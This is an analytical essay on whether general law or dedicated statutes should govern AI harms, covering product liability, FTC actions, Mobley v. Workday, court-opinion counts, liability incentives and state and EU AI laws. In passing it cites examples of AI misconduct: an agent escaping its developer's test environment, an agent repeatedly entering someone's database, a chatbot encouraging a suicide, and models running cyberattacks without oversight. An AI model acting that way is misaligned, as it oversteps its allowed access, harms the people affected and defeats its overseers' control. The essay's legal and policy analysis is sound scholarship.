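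Calo expected AI to strain foreseeability, which is in dispute in another case. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what a gunman at Florida State University was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. But AI can also make harm easier to foresee. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026), a study of federal court opinions, describes litigation against Uber in which a machine-learning model had flagged a ride as high-risk for sexual assault. The company allegedly neither changed the driver nor warned the passenger, and the assault took place.

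### Europe rewrites the general rule

The European Union addressed some of these questions in its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The directive expressly makes software a product, and its recitals mention AI systems. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release, and manufacturers can be liable for defects in the updates they control.

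The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Herbosch notes that the EU considered a presumption of causality specifically for victims of AI but never adopted it. European lawmakers put a similar idea into general products law, as critics of AI exceptionalism would advise. They still had to pass a new law to do this, so the old rules were not enough.

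The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for being wrongly turned down for a job or a loan by software.

### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Neither definition depends on the technology, so the FTC could join three other agencies in April 2023 in declaring that AI is not exempt from existing law.

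Deception is the easier charge to prove, because a judge can compare a sales pitch with the facts without knowing how a model works. Yu and Hutson recount that in *FTC v. Click Profit*, a court found that the defendants had made false or unsubstantiated claims about using AI to pick profitable products to sell online.

The FTC's authority over unfair practices could extend to how companies build and test their models. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that Anthropic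 said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design.

A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not establish guilt. But the inquiry complicates the argument that relying on general law spares companies from premature rules. An agency can press a company to change a model's design under a statute that does not mention models, and the company has no specific rule it could have followed to avoid that pressure.

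Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, so its reach depends on which cases the FTC chooses to bring. States have their own consumer laws, most of which allow private suits, and their attorneys general are active. On October 14, 2026, eight of them filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI that share long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) observe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations resemble claims about teenagers and social media that Meta had recently settled.

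### Discrimination and Mobley v. Workday

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. Disparate impact is a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. An employer that tells its software to reject everyone over 55 commits disparate treatment. If the software instead favours recent graduates, and so advances 60 of every 100 younger applicants but only 30 of every 100 older ones, older applicants can claim disparate impact, and the employer must justify the practice. Disparate impact suits AI well because a model can produce such a pattern without anyone intending it.

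Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of personnel software, in 2023. He said that companies using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 positions, and he alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer, and Judge Rita Lin did not accept that it was an employment agency. But she held that it could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly handed it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. According to the law firm Akin, the ruling relied heavily on how much the software decided by itself, so automation helped bring Workday within existing discrimination law.

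Lin has ruled for the applicants on most of the legal questions since then. In May 2025 she let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join the age claim. In March 2026 she held that the federal age discrimination statute allows job applicants to claim disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026), so the same claim would probably fail in Chicago or Atlanta. In June she allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly ran its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain that she treated the company as directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers were also liable (*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately (Law360, *Mobley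 v. Workday, Inc*.).

The dispute is now about evidence. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse a class action on the other claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of these people, and that recruiters at each employer made the decisions. The company also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over contained no ages.

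Lin will hear these arguments, which come from only one side, on March 9, 2027. If she agrees with them, applicants may have to prove their cases one at a time, which few could afford. The missing ages are a problem for anyone who relies on disparate impact, because nobody can measure whether a trait puts people at a disadvantage if the records leave it out.

Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact, the discrimination theory that suits AI best. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department were two of four agencies that committed to enforcing existing law against AI. The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case and cited its own guidance on AI in hiring, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On April 23, 2025, President Trump ordered both agencies to stop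 using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The EEOC told its staff to close its remaining disparate-impact charges by the end of September. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, which forbids discrimination by recipients of federal money.

A president cannot repeal a statute, though, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, in 1991. Workers and applicants can still sue under it once they have filed a charge with the EEOC and received notice of their right to sue. AARP, which represents older Americans, has backed the theory in Mobley's case, as Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports. But the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private plaintiffs cannot enforce the disparate-impact rules under Title VI. A student harmed by unintentional bias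 in a federally funded university's software therefore depended on the agencies to enforce those rules.

### What 559 court opinions record

Yu and Hutson tried to measure the whole field by searching a government archive for federal opinions that mention AI in their first ten pages. After removing the irrelevant ones, they had 559, dated from 2006 to 2026. In 217 of these, AI was only a tool used in the litigation, often by a party to write a bad filing. The other 342 break down as follows.

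| Subject of dispute | Opinions |
|---|---|
| Intellectual property | 135 |
| Consumer protection | 86 |
| Data protection | 43 |
| Harmful conduct, mainly tort | 38 |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 |
| Competition | 18 |

In 57 of the intellectual property opinions, one owner of an AI system sued another. Courts decided these disputes mostly under existing doctrine, so general law clearly applies to AI. On these numbers, it mainly settles disputes over ownership and misrepresentation.

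Yu and Hutson compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Discrimination or unequal performance accounted for 147 incidents in the database (14.88 percent), while discrimination accounted for 22 of the 342 opinions (about 6 percent). The database also listed 261 incidents of unsafe or failing systems (26.42 percent), for which the study found no clear counterpart among the opinions. This second comparison means little because courts sort cases by legal claim, so a suit over a system that fails and injures someone appears under harmful conduct.

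The study is more persuasive on why cases end early. Plaintiffs in federal court need a concrete injury to have standing, so usually nobody can sue there over a dangerous near miss. Many contracts send disputes to private arbitration, which may produce no public ruling. But Bot Mutiny reports that a judge refused to send a subscription dispute with xAI to arbitration because the notice on xAI's sign-up page was not conspicuous enough.

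Section 230, a 1996 statute, stops courts from treating online services as the publisher of what other people post. In *Force v. Facebook*, a federal appeals court held that the statute barred claims over algorithms that had recommended content linked to terrorist attacks, so the court never asked whether the algorithms caused harm. Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects text that a chatbot composes itself.

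Yu and Hutson also blame a requirement to prove intent, which they say applies under constitutional law and often under Title VII. They are right about constitutional claims, but *Mobley* is going forward under Title VII on disparate impact alone, which does not require proof of intent.

Their counts also have limitations. They searched only for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", which misses opinions that mention only an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system". A language model, GPT-5, did most of the coding, although it agreed closely with the human coders on a sample of 50 cases. They covered only federal courts, so the counts exclude *Raine* and the cases joined to it.

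Even a perfect count of opinions would not show that the law fails. Opinions come from disputes that the parties could not settle, so an area of clear and effective law may produce very few. No opinion results when a company tests its hiring software for fear of a lawsuit. Many incidents in the database may also have broken no American law, or happened abroad. The shortage of discrimination opinions is consistent both with a law that deters well and with one that victims cannot use. *Mobley* is better evidence that the law is difficult to use, because the obstacles are visible in that case.

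The data protection opinions suggest that a law is more usable when violations are easy to prove. Many arose under biometric privacy statutes, especially an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting someone's facial geometry or fingerprints and sets fixed damages for failing to do so. Yu and Hutson found that plaintiffs often challenge how a company gathered its data or advertised its product, even when the system's output harmed them, because those claims are easier to prove. In Illinois, it is easier to sue a company for scanning faces without permission than for using software that identifies the wrong person.

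## The case for dedicated AI laws and the answers to it

Some supporters of dedicated AI law think highly of ordinary courts. Ramakrishnan (2026), who teaches law at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence should be the main basis of liability for companies that build the most capable models. He likes that negligence can cover both a chatbot that encourages a suicide and an agent that escapes from its developer's own test environment, a case products liability might not reach. He thinks judges can repair some of negligence law's weaknesses themselves. For example, if a model does something that would be a serious crime for a person, they could let a jury infer carelessness from that alone.

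Yet he concludes that ex ante regulation is "urgently required". In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that such regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging.

### The incentive not to look

Liability can make it costly for a company to study its own risks. Suppose a developer finds in testing that its model sometimes helps users plan cyberattacks, then releases the model with safeguards that later fail. The test report helps a victim prove that the model could cause such harm and that the company knew it, which may justify punitive damages. A victim suing a competitor that never ran the test would not have this evidence.

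The rules on causation can also reward the riskier way of releasing a model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what users do with it. If it instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for anyone to download, victims of an attack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan adds that makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods face similar temptations, but regulators can require them to test their products and report hazards.

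Testing can also help a defendant. OpenAI has answered the Raine family's suit partly by pointing to its safety testing. Lawsuits also force companies to disclose information. The family alleges, for instance, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. But a suit usually starts after someone has been hurt, and it can uncover only research that the company did. Ramakrishnan relies mainly on experience with toxic substances and other dangerous products, so it is uncertain how much testing AI companies forgo for this reason.

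### Harm beyond a company's means

Damages also lose their deterrent effect once they exceed what a company owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three levels of safety. The last two columns below are derived from his figures.

| Safety level | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss if always liable |
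|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the basic level is cheapest for the developer, at $60 million including its expected loss. The comprehensive level would cost $190 million more than the basic one and prevent another $1.8 billion of expected harm, but most of that benefit would go to other people.

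He argues that negligence gives better incentives here because a careful company can escape liability. That works if a court accepts the advanced level as reasonable, since the developer then spends $50 million and owes no damages. But a court applying the Learned Hand test would require the comprehensive level, because the last $150 million spent on it prevents $800 million of expected harm. That level costs $200 million in total, so the developer would still save money by choosing the basic level and risking bankruptcy. The example therefore supports his case for regulation more than his preference for negligence.

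A company that already faces ruin may also gamble. Suppose it has $5 billion and will probably owe $20 billion for an earlier accident. A new project has a one-in-five chance of earning $30 billion and otherwise causes $10 billion of harm. On average, the project costs society $2 billion. The owners should still want it, because success would leave them with $15 billion, and failure would lose them only the $5 billion they would probably have lost anyway.

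Defenders of tort law could answer that companies should carry insurance, which would make more money available to pay claims. But a legal duty to insure is itself an ex ante rule, and insurers would have to be willing to cover losses of this size.

### Four repairs to liability

Ramakrishnan considers four ways in which legislatures could improve these incentives without creating a regulator:

1. A developer that loses a tort suit pays extra damages if it failed to discover and disclose the harmful incident.
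2. It pays extra if it did not employ competent, independent investigators to look for that kind of risk.
3. After a catastrophe, its officers and directors are personally liable if the company had no such investigators.
4. The company or its leaders face penalties or further liability if it left out a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the catastrophe.

The first two would increase the penalty for ignorance, and the other two would impose liability on people who might otherwise escape it when a company goes bankrupt. He still doubts that they would be enough, because exposure to liability creates the bad incentives. All four also depend on someone winning a lawsuit after the harm. Extra damages wouldn't deter a company that can't pay the ordinary ones, and few directors could contribute much towards $200 billion.

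### Harms without a plaintiff

Tort law also depends on someone bringing a lawsuit. If a pricing agent wrongly charges two million people $3 each, the total harm is $6 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $3. After a near miss, there may be no plaintiff.

General law has partial answers. Class actions combine small claims, state attorneys general can sue on behalf of the public, and the FTC can act before anyone is hurt. These tools work less well for a risk that only the developer knows about, because an attorney general has to know what to investigate.

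Some scholars therefore want expert regulators who can look for such risks. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) proposed an agency that would certify systems but could not ban them. Makers of certified systems would face limited tort liability, while sellers of uncertified ones would be strictly liable. Both agencies would have more power than the advisory commission Calo suggested.

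Dickinson, who defends the common law against technology-specific statutes, treats the FDA, the American drug regulator, as a warning. The public blames the agency when it approves a harmful drug, but nobody can identify the patients who died because a good drug arrived late, so its staff have reason to be too cautious. This objection is strong against Tutt's plan but weaker against Scherer's, which would let companies sell uncertified systems at their own risk.

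Regulators would also have trouble finding independent experts. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded and largely staff many of the organisations that test models, and that some probably still own shares in their old employers. These organisations also depend on the companies for access to the models. A law could give them a right of access, but that right wouldn't remove the conflict of interest created by the shares.

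### What the new statutes add

Several governments have now passed laws that impose duties on AI developers before anyone is hurt.

| Law | Main additions | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
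| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers | Powers in force since August 2, 2026 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the duties in California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains the audits. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, extortion or theft if a human did it. A developer must publish its plans for such events even if none has ever happened, and a damages suit could not make it do that.

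These laws partly address the worry about hidden research, because developers must now disclose some information. But companies still have a reason to hide research, since plaintiffs may use whatever they publish. The penalties in New York are also small. The RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. Neither California nor New York makes developers ask permission before releasing a model.

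The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). It can also act while a dangerous model is still on sale, without waiting for a victim to prove causation.

### The case for restraint

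The case for dedicated AI laws assumes that legislators know enough to write them, and Dickinson, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that they don't. Besides technical facts, they would need to know how millions of people weigh convenience against risk, which many of those people don't know themselves until they have to choose. For example, a ban on deceptive political deepfakes might also suppress good parody, and nobody can say which effect matters more.

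Legislators who lack knowledge tend to ask the industry for it, which invites regulatory capture, where companies shape the rules that bind them. Dickinson's example is California's privacy act of 2018. Legislators rushed the bill through to head off a privacy ballot initiative funded by a property developer, and they relied partly on guidance from lobbyists. The act's definitions were vague, and large companies could absorb the compliance costs more easily than small ones. Dickinson concedes that the act still expanded users' rights.

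He also objects that agencies cannot pursue every violation and that officials may choose targets for political or career reasons. But general law has the same problem, as the federal retreat from disparate impact showed.

His main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress wrote to stop hackers from breaking into sensitive computers. Later amendments extended it to practically any machine connected to the internet and allowed private suits. The act punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access". Once most people used computers at work, that phrase could arguably cover an employee who checked personal email against company policy. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the government applied it to a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for private reasons. The Supreme Court ruled for the officer by six votes to three, holding that the phrase does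 not cover people who misuse information they are entitled to see.

This is good evidence that a law about a technology can outgrow its purpose, but it's less clear that specificity was the cause. Dickinson prefers flexible standards to detailed rules when technology changes quickly, yet the problem here was a flexible phrase that prosecutors could stretch. The act also fills a gap in tort law. Ramakrishnan describes an AI agent that repeatedly enters someone's database, damaging nothing but forcing the owner to spend heavily on protection. Tort law offers no remedy for that, so he suggests that courts borrow from the act to create one.

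SB 53 could become outdated for the opposite reason, because its definition is so precise. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computation, so some dangerous ones may fall below the threshold. The statute requires a state department to recommend new definitions every year, but legislators would still have to adopt them.

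The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues on economic grounds for waiting, because a bad rule is hard to reverse and a legislature can write a better one after seeing what goes wrong. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice open "option value". ICLE also worries that the fixed costs of compliance weigh most on small firms, but New York's revenue threshold addresses much of that concern.

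ICLE cites a 2004 statute on commercial human spaceflight as a precedent for waiting. Congress barred federal regulators from issuing safety rules for these flights until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred, and a commercial space industry grew in the meantime. But operators needed licences, had to tell passengers about the risks in writing, and had to disclose their vehicles' safety records. The statute was a dedicated law built around disclosure, so it is a better precedent for SB 53 than for leaving AI to general law.

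Waiting to legislate is most valuable when mistakes are small and lawmakers can learn from them. If the first serious accident could cost $200 billion, a legislature may learn too late. ICLE says that safety protocols, disclosures and audits have little correlation with safety, but it cites no evidence. Disclosure would also produce some of the information that ICLE wants lawmakers to wait for.

### Colorado's early law

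Colorado's AI Act is a test of the argument for restraint. The state enacted it in May 2024, before most other legislatures had acted. The law required developers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care.

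Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to June 30. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to challenge it. On May 14, before the act had taken effect, the state repealed it and replaced it with SB 26-189 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the replacement as moving the focus from the technology itself to its real-world outcomes.

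The new act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but in early October Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after xAI sued. The attorney general had scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for October 26.

Critics of early legislation can fairly cite Colorado's experience. Businesses spent two years preparing for duties that never came into force and so never protected any job applicants. But Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, which counts against Dickinson's prediction that such laws will be hard to repeal. The episode shows that legislators can write a poor early rule and then correct it, though at some cost to the companies that had tried to comply.

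### Using general law to block state law

The claim that existing law is enough is also used to argue that Congress should stop states from passing AI laws. ICLE reasons that if existing law is enough, state AI laws add little protection, but their costs multiply as more states act. A developer can't easily train a different model for each state, so the strictest state may end up setting the rule for the whole country.

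ICLE would therefore have Congress override state laws on the design, development, training and validation of AI models, while letting states enforce tort, consumer protection and civil rights law. The two are hard to separate in a statute. The Raine family's claim of defective design, for example, falls under general law but also concerns how a company designed its model. ICLE's template, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the act stopped states from using general consumer protection law against misleading fare advertisements. An AI statute with equally broad wording could override some of the law that ICLE relies on, unless Congress expressly protected it.

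In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, reads the ban as leaving common law in place, so courts could still apply negligence to AI. But he thinks it would have blocked most of the state anti-discrimination measures he surveys. One of these is an Illinois amendment to the state's existing civil rights statute, which bans discriminatory uses of AI in employment and requires employers to disclose when they use it. A ban like this could therefore block enforcement even when legislators follow the advice to amend general law, if their amendment mentions AI.

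After the Senate vote, the White House tried other routes. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported on a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. There was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*

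The RISE Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would create an exception to general law by protecting developers from civil suits when learned professionals use their models, as long as the developers met certain transparency and documentation requirements. A patient whose doctor used such a model could lose a claim against the developer that ordinary tort law would have allowed. Supporters of the bill are asking for special treatment for AI, so they can't also rely on the principle that the same law should apply to everyone.

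### Narrower laws

Herbosch rejects both a moratorium and most of the EU AI Act. A moratorium would leave victims with the same problems of proof. The act adds duties without settling how older law applies. For example, it requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias but does not specify which measure of fairness to use. A company can comply with the act and still break discrimination law. A similar system outside the high-risk category is exempt from most of the duties, even though it can discriminate just as badly.

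He would have legislatures add a few inexpensive procedural duties that make existing law work better. Developers would document how they tested a model and how it performed, which would give an injured person evidence to use in court. The Illinois disclosure rule also helps, because applicants can't challenge an automated rejection if they don't know software was involved. He also likes California's SB 813, which he says would let certified developers use their certification as evidence of reasonable care. Mills reports that California enacted the bill in 2026.

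Such duties address the problems of proof in *Mobley* and in negligence suits, but they do less about a developer that cannot pay for the harm it might cause. Herbosch approves of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules for general-purpose models because they keep regulators informed at fairly low cost. These are dedicated AI laws, so he supports some special rules, though a narrower set than the EU's.

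In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst, Barocas and Venkatasubramanian argue that legislators should stop treating predictive and generative AI as one target. Many existing policy tools assume a predictive system with a known purpose. For example, an auditor can test a hiring model on applications and compare the results for men and women. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, since it might screen applicants for one customer and write advertisements for another. Several companies may also have shaped the final product. Wang and colleagues call such models a poor regulatory target because they are so general and adaptable.

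This is a serious problem for laws that classify systems by use, as Colorado's first act did. It matters less for the RAISE Act, which selects developers partly by revenue, so New York can require a large company to report a critical safety incident without first deciding what its model is for. But a rejected job applicant can't learn from that report whether an employer's version of the model discriminates. Someone still has to test the hiring tool to find that out.
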